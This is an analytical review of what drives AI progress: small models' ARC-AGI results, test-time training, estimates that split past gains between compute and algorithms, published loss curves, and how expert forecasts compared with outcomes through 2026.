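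TRM's score may not depend on its recursion. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* matched it with a small plain transformer that trained for an hour and a half. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treated the grids as images and reached 60.4 per cent with standard vision networks. The best result of this kind on ARC-AGI-1 comes from the technology company Cognizant, whose *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

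| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% |

Four hours on an H100 at full speed is roughly 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs. With that much compute, Cognizant's network did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as o3 had at its lower compute setting, though the network was tested on the public puzzles and o3 on the hidden ones. This kind of puzzle therefore doesn't require a huge training run.

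All three systems did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-5.6 did about as well on both. One explanation is that broad pretraining helps a model combine rules, while a small specialist model mostly learns them one at a time. If so, the specialists are catching up. Faisal mentions a 76-million-weight model trained from scratch that reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest.

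### Training on the puzzle itself

Many of the best small systems rely on test-time training, which updates a network's weights on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve. The developer's program makes many variants of the puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring its grids. The network trains on these variants and answers the test in each one. The program then undoes the changes in the answers and chooses between them by vote. In the strictest form, the network returns to its earlier weights before the next puzzle.

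Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, varied the amount of this training while holding the method fixed. They used TRM and the vision network of Hu and colleagues, and trained neither on the evaluation puzzles in advance. Training each network on about 20 times as many examples at test time raised its ARC-AGI-1 score in every comparison. The median gain was 6.1 points for the vision network and 5.4 for TRM. With the extra training, running all 400 puzzles took 149 to 198 GPU-hours instead of 10 to 18.

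Pretraining had a less consistent effect. It raised TRM's best score from 19.6 to 37.5 per cent, but the vision network's only from 35.5 to 40.0. More than tripling pretraining on the same puzzles always helped TRM, but helped the vision network in only four of eight comparisons. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. The large ones suggest that using more compute on the new problem reliably helps these networks, while how much pretraining helps depends on the architecture.

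### A program with no neural network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, without using a neural network. An evolutionary search changes and recombines candidate programs, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for things like movement and counting. AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035.

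Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, although those scores came from hidden puzzles. They see AlexNot as an argument for hybrids, not for a return to purely symbolic AI. When they combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with 24.03 per cent, the pair scored 31.53 per cent. AlexNot probably added only a few points if they used the later public release of NVARC. Nguyen and Trinh found that this release averages 28.96 per cent by itself, and that identical runs differ by about two points.

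The search in AlexNot is general, but people wrote the concepts it searches with. Its results show that very little computation is enough to solve some ARC puzzles when people supply the right concepts. They provide little evidence about how a system could learn those concepts itself.

### The 91 per cent offline win

In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent, working with Simon Frieder's Fields Model Initiative in Vienna. Three other teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. Under the rules in ARC Prize (2026), entries run without internet access, so they cannot use Claude or GPT. They must finish within twelve hours on four modest GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

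The limits apply only to the final run, so this result does not by itself show that clever methods matter more than compute. Entrants can start from a pretrained open model, and the compute used to train that model belongs in the total. The initiative's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), credits "open-source AI" but does not name the model that Chen started from.

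Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the same contest, worked with pretrained models of 4 billion to 125 billion weights. Training a 27-billion-weight model like one of theirs on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, several hundred thousand times what Cognizant's network used. Training the base model of Chen's system may have taken a similar amount, so the 91.25 per cent can't count as a low-compute result until that model is identified.

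Nguyen and Trinh's own results are useful because they recorded what helped. Their 27-billion-parameter model rose from 26.81 to 44.03 per cent, mostly because of changes in how they ran it. They capped the length of its reasoning, gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model follow each answer with a program that could be checked against the examples. ARC Prize had tested the same base model without a time limit, and it scored 22.8 per cent on low reasoning effort and 42.4 per cent on a very high setting. Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67 per cent, came from a larger model with a similar program-checking tool.

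The two researchers generated 95,993 extra training puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but no version of their smallest model that trained on these puzzles did better than one that trained on 1,920 real ones. Variety had helped greatly in the controlled experiments on new combinations, but the artificial puzzles may have been varied in the wrong way. For example, their grids were about twice the usual size, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10 per cent of pairs, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation puzzles.

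In mid-2026, the team Tufa Labs won an interim prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest with an open 27-billion-weight model that plays by writing and running code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team credited better base models and the ability to see the board as an image, and found that hand-made tools made the system worse. This resembles the bitter lesson on a small scale.

A year earlier, ARC Prize had judged in its 2025 analysis that engineering had become the main limit on accuracy in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, while reaching that accuracy efficiently still needed new scientific ideas. It looks right about accuracy, since four teams closed the gap within a year. Its claim about efficiency is harder to assess because, although the final runs became cheap, the entries that relied on pretrained models moved much of the cost to an earlier stage.

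### Practice on the format and built-in knowledge

High scores may partly reflect practice. The hidden puzzles are new, so a model can't recall their answers, but it may have trained on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize found a sign of such training in Gemini 3. ARC Prize's tests present the grids as digits and never mention colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used for those digits on ARC's website. ARC Prize believes this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles but can't say how much.

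Knowing the colour scheme doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. The larger worry is that, with enough practice, a solver recognises a familiar type of puzzle instead of discovering its rule. Rogers makes this complaint about benchmarks, saying that developers collect examples of every pattern the test contains. Vakde points out that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. A solver therefore has to recombine concepts from the training puzzles, which is real abstraction but easier than forming a new concept.

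Comparing scores across versions of ARC gives a rough check of whether a model's skill transfers. GPT-5.6 scored over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so its skill at grid puzzles transferred poorly to games built on the same core knowledge. Part of that drop came from harsher scoring and from the loss of the model's reasoning between moves. Even with its reasoning kept, it still scored far below its results on the older tests.

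The small networks benefit instead from knowledge that people built in. Cognizant's programmers gave every cell its row and column, and trained the network on recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of each puzzle. In the worked puzzle, recoloured copies would teach a network that the rule doesn't depend on the particular colours, so people supplied the kind of abstraction the test is supposed to measure. Cognizant also used hand-written checks to discard answers that broke a pattern shared by all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size.

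In terms of Chollet's ratio, the small networks have large priors, the language models have vast experience, and neither kind of system is close to a person on both. The comparison still counts against the claim that only enormous training runs can produce these abstractions. It is much weaker evidence that better methods could replace such runs in general, because Cognizant's network can only solve grid puzzles.

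Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says its tasks will require inventing a new idea instead of applying a known one. The first three versions deliberately used only concepts that nearly everyone has, so even GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score does not show whether a model can form a concept that neither its designers nor its training data supplied.

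## How much past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Companies changed their models' training, data and test-time compute at roughly the same time, and they publish too little for anyone to say how much each change contributed to progress on ARC. Pretraining has a longer public record, which several groups have used to divide past progress between compute and methods. They estimate how much extra compute an old method would need to match a new one.

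### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Researchers first need a formula for what compute buys. The usual one adds a floor to the power law for loss:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A scales the reducible loss, and α sets how fast that loss falls as compute C grows.

The formula assumes that developers divide their compute sensibly between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a law under which most of any increase should go into the network. With ten times the compute, developers would make the network 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that network and text should grow at about the same rate. Their formula for a network with N weights and D tokens of text is:

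L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how much extra compute developers would have needed if they had followed the older law, Kaplan's. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, a developer following Kaplan's law would train a network of about 50 billion weights on 43 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.22. A developer following the Chinchilla law would train 5.8 billion weights on 370 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.12, or could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The network design and the update rule are the same in both cases, so the whole saving comes from a better balance between network size and training data.

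### Savings that grow with scale

Researchers express algorithmic improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/f, the gain is f.

A new method can lower A, which gives the same gain at any scale, or raise α, which gives a gain that grows with compute. Suppose the old method has an α of 0.1. A method that lowers A by 10 per cent has a gain of (1/0.9)^(1/0.1), or about 2.9. A method that raises α to 0.125 and matches the old one at 10^18 FLOP has a gain of (C / 10^18)^0.2.

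| Compute with the old method | Gain if A falls by 10 per cent | Gain if α rises from 0.1 to 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.9 | 1 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.9 | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 | 16 |

At 10^15 FLOP, the steeper method would need four times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher who tried it at that scale would probably drop it. This makes Sutton's advice to look for algorithms that scale with computation hard to follow in practice.

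### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered published results of language models on text from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection, and tested 25 models themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 came with enough information to use. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each year multiplies the effective number of weights and tokens by a constant, so a network from 2020 counts as larger than one of the same size from 2015.

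Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues give the total reduction as a factor of about 22,000, or a little over 14 halvings. The compute used grew about ten-million-fold in the same period. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by their base-10 logarithms, 4.3 for algorithms and 7 for compute, which gives compute about 60 per cent. Ho and colleagues likewise concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms.

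Research on images shows a similar split. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Another study attributes 25 to 70 per cent of the gains in image classification to algorithms and 30 to 55 per cent to compute. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues made in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept its original size but used a modern loss function, update rule and regularisation, and it made 60 per cent fewer errors.

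The language estimate has a serious weakness, because it assumes everyone's methods were equally good in any one year. But a rich laboratory in 2022 probably had both more chips and better methods than a university group. When the two go together, a statistical fit can't separate their effects on the loss. Parker Whitfill made this criticism in 2025, and correcting for it might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's 2026 review of the subject, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

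The fit also assumes that progress works like a lower coefficient A, never like a higher exponent α. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose. So they couldn't tell from the historical record alone whether the savings from better methods were a constant factor or grew with scale.

### Training the old networks again

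Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new model designs on the same text and tuned the learning rate for each in the same way.

They began with ablations, changing one part of a small transformer at a time and measuring the effect on the compute needed. The parts included the activation function (how a unit transforms its sum), the way the network encodes word order, normalisation, and the optimiser (the exact form of the update rule). Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from an older type of network, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap.

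Including generous estimates from other studies raises the total to only a factor of 76, far below 22,000. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might contribute a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6.

The missing progress seems to come from changes that help more at larger scales. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights and their largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The fitted exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much.

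A transformer with four post-2017 improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern value. The improvements lowered the curve a little but barely changed its slope. Replacing the optimiser made little difference to the slope either.

Extrapolated to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, these curves give a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
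|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's law | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's law to the Chinchilla law | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two changes multiply to about 1,302, which on a logarithmic scale is 88 per cent of the total of 3,360 (natural logarithms of 7.17 and 8.12). Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger than that total. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

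That extrapolation to 2023 goes about 100,000 times beyond the compute used in the experiments. The fits begin at 10^16 FLOP, and the experiments go little further than 10^17. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the measured result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the work, which Epoch AI's review discusses, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and gave a total of over 20,000.

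Uneven tuning may also skew the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have hardly tried with LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than its curve predicts. The small ablation gains and the transformer's steeper slope are fairly reliable at the sizes tested. The figure of 3,360 is much less reliable, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain under the other exponents tested.

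### Why there is no single split

If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the slopes, there is no unique way to divide past progress between compute and algorithms. For a developer in 2012 with only enough compute for a tiny network, the transformer would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of perhaps ten. The saving reached a factor of hundreds only because compute budgets also grew, by about 4.1 times a year. The transformer and the extra compute were therefore complements, though not strict ones.

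The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with ever larger budgets, its compute-equivalent gain would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody had invented anything.

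Most of the algorithmic progress is absent at small scales. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. University groups have therefore probably gained far less from a decade of new methods than the large companies have.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how much more compute recurrent networks would have needed, if Gwern is right that they would have worked with more. Compute for training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 352-fold increase takes about three and a half years. By this estimate, the language models of 2023 could have been built without the transformer, but they would have arrived several years later, and the delay would grow with each new generation.

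### How much of the gain was better data

Epoch AI's review covers more recent years and more kinds of improvement. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability now falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He calls the underlying evidence shoddy, and the error bars on the estimates he collected run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. A more concrete case is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard set of exam questions. The improvement implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

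*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because although the first comes from Ho and colleagues, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests much faster progress, based on how little compute newer models need to match abilities that older ones already had. The discussion of that post suggests that such figures may be too high because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data.

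A tenfold yearly gain would amount to a gain of about a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and a different form of attention, but the two designs look too similar to explain a factor of that size. Ho offers two explanations, scale-dependence (as in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues) and data. Both probably hold to some extent.

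Ho relies mainly on Beren Millidge for the case about data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture and generate much of it with other models. They also pay for data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute that trained the larger model, so it overstates the saving. Distillation can copy an existing ability into another model with little extra compute, but this kind of figure doesn't show that anyone could have first developed the ability with so little.

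Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the last year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods, which need larger runs to show their advantage. But he isn't fully convinced that data is the explanation, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the two factors directly and found separate gains of 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for model design. Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain, but replacing the 2019 model and data with those of 2025 gave a total saving of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As with the ablations, combining separately measured gains overstates what the improvements achieve together.

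The experiment also leaves out what may be the most important contribution of model design, which is making huge amounts of compute usable. Many improvements stop large networks from failing during training, for example when gradients become enormous or vanish, without making small networks more efficient. An experiment that stops at 10^19 FLOP can hardly measure this benefit.

It is unclear whether the advantage from data lasts at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one. Most of the datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* were selections from the same web crawl. Developers can't select from a fixed stock indefinitely, so Kim and colleagues looked for methods that get more out of limited text.

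In 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms in the narrower sense were starting to matter more again. Reinforcement learning had begun to work on language models, DeepSeek had changed the attention mechanism, and more people were using a new optimiser called Muon. But the success of reinforcement learning also depended heavily on data, because it can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds, and better pretraining had made models succeed often enough.

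### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves add

All these estimates depend on data about how well base models predict text, which companies rarely disclose. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token. If the logarithms are natural, raising e to that power gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

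| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

Pachocki argues that this number has tracked the appearance of new abilities remarkably well, and proposes that companies agree on limits based on it. He grants that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value. Gwern had the same problem in 2020 when trying to predict what GPT-3's successors would learn.

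In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity figure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

Some of that flat stretch could be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Microsoft has since provided one clean comparison with OpenAI, using OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

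Kaplan, whose 2020 law began much of this work, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He replied on 4 December with the loss curve of the Claude models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Kaplan mainly argued that reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's capability without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

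| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is weaker than both reasoning models. Scores also rose across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, though their loss was nearly the same.

Compute also contributed to this progress, since reinforcement learning requires it and reasoning models use more of it to answer each question. OpenAI's series doesn't list the training compute behind each model, so we can't tell from it how much of the later fall in loss came from compute and how much from algorithms. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part of it to AI doing some of the work.

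According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Since the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, this is good evidence that recent progress didn't depend on ever larger training runs. It doesn't show whether the progress came from better data, better learning algorithms or something else.

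### Efficiency at prediction and efficiency at abstraction

Pretraining loss can be a poor measure of abstraction. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and o3 scored 75.7 per cent, yet their pretraining losses differ by 0.002. Either reinforcement learning gave o3 more abstract representations, or it taught the model to make better use of representations that GPT-4o already had. Greenblatt got GPT-4o to solve half the public puzzles by having it write programs, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

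None of these studies of past progress tested whether a representation carries over to cases left out of training. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error, while *Pretraining progress is mostly data* and most of the studies in Epoch AI's review used benchmark scores. The transformer's 352-fold advantage over the LSTM could therefore be much larger or much smaller for abstraction than for prediction.

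Compute-equivalent gain may be undefined for some abstractions. Gundlach and colleagues note that this happens when the old method levels off before it reaches the target, because no amount of compute would then be enough. Some of the controlled experiments found failures that might be of this kind. For example, the networks trained by Raventós and colleagues moved closer to memorising as they received more examples of too few tasks. Measured compute savings can cover only what both the old and new methods achieve, so they omit the cases in which a new method would matter most.

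For small tasks with a known rule, researchers can measure how much compute a better algorithm saves in learning an abstraction. Lee and colleagues altered the update rule and made grokking about 20 times faster in running time, which comes close to a compute-equivalent gain of this kind. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for large models.

### The compute needed to find better algorithms

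Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Peter Barnett's 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 GPUs. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, however, the compute required doubled every year.

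Counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable, but the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they are very unequal. The few that bring large gains at scale matter most, and these are hard to recognise in small tests. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss ideas that would work at larger scale. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of effort, because the method relies on abilities that only larger models have.

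The transformer is a partial counterexample, since the models in the original paper were trained on one machine with eight GPUs. Its inventors could see an advantage at that size, but couldn't have known how much it would grow.

Economists ask whether research compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a company short of chips can make up for it with more researchers, human or automated. If they are complements, extra researchers soon run short of compute for their experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value above 1 means fairly easily, and a value near 0 means hardly at all.

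In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers. The elasticity was well above 1 when they counted research compute in the ordinary way, but near 0 when they allowed for the growing amount of compute needed to run a test at the scale of the best current models.

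The choice between the two estimates depends on how often researchers need to run tests near the frontier. Barnett's catalogue suggests that many useful ideas don't need such tests, which favours the first estimate, while scale-dependence favours the second. Whitfill and Wu had only about ten years of data from four companies, so they couldn't determine statistically which estimate is right.

Ho leans towards the second view. He points out that earlier models of automated research attributed progress to research effort that may have come from larger training runs, and so probably overestimated what extra researchers could achieve without more compute. He makes an exception for data. If most recent gains came from better training data, automated researchers might find many more of them without much larger runs, because they can test different ways of filtering text on small models and keep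 whatever works. However, small models seem to benefit most from careful filtering, so some of those gains might not carry over to large ones.

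## Expert opinion and forecasts

Researchers can estimate how fast methods have improved, but they can't tell from that record whether the next ability will need a new idea. Many people therefore rely on expert judgement, and some of those judgements are now old enough to check.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted poll is the survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

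There were 475 respondents. According to a summary by the researcher Teun van der Weij, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked in companies. The Decoder reports that 53 per cent were from North America. Academics have far less compute than the big companies and make their careers by finding new methods, so these respondents may be more inclined to think that new methods matter.

The question's wording is a bigger problem. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and its meaning was changing while the report's panel worked, from summer 2024 to spring 2025, because OpenAI introduced models that reason at length in that period. Some respondents may have counted those models as a current approach and others as a new one. The question also didn't cover what else would be needed. Someone who expects AGI from more compute plus one modest change to the transformer and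 someone who wants to replace neural networks altogether could both answer "unlikely". The result is good evidence that few of these researchers thought scale alone would be enough in early 2025, but it doesn't show that 76 per cent thought algorithms were the bottleneck.

### Five positions and the interests behind them

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in remarks that Transformer reprints. He also argued that models generalise much worse than people and that a hundred times more scale would not transform them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less compute than OpenAI or Google, so it would benefit if ideas mattered most. LeCun and Sutton have a similar interest, since each has founded a company to build an alternative.

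Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since at least 2022 that scaling won't lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. He doesn't run an AI laboratory, but his books and newsletter sell partly because of his reputation as a sceptic. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* seized on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive in early 2026. Altman had bet that there was another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM.

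Marcus reads this as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but the two statements are compatible. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown to a few hundredfold by 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a second gain of that size would equal several years of growth in compute. A company would want that gain even if the transformer could eventually reach AGI without it. Altman also has to raise money for data centres, and the hope that AI will help find a breakthrough is a reason to build more of them.

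Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, gave roughly even odds in a July 2025 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman on whether scaling existing ideas would be enough or new ones were needed. In May 2026 he was more specific about what might be missing, arguing in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* that AGI will have to understand the physical world and that planning in images rather than text would almost certainly be needed. This view also suits his employer, Google, which sells video models.

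Dario Amodei makes the clearest case for scale, and his company, Anthropic, needs investors to pay for the compute. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with a few factors: the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep improving the model at any scale, and a few measures that keep training stable. Because these factors include data and the objective, someone who believes the hypothesis could accept many of the experimental results that favour improving either one. Amodei and Sutskever disagree mostly about whether developers' existing objectives are good enough.

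Companies' spending is harder to fake than their opinions. Google's chief executive told Alex Kantrowitz in October 2026 that its cloud business was giving up revenue to leave chips for frontier models (Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*). That is a costly bet on compute, but researchers also use the same chips for experiments to find new methods. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis had said in January that the field was being slowed both by a lack of memory chips and by companies keeping their research private.

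### How the forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

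| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

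Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. Although he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, two of his formal forecasts were wrong because they predicted slower progress than occurred. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend. The faster trend continued, but most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

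This record is strong evidence against the view that progress would stall. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the progress, because Todd credits pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at test time and software that lets models act as agents. People who emphasize compute and people who emphasize methods can each cite some of these in support. The record is also consistent with Sutskever's position, since companies had to change how they trained models to stay on the faster trend.

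By contrast, Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong. He and Todd are judging different things, since a model can beat every benchmark forecast without being AGI. Todd considers even *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, only somewhat too fast. But in July 2025, when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted something close to the progress that followed in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

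### The proofs of autumn 2026

Hardly anyone expected AI to progress so fast in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Those are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Computers have checked every step of that proof.

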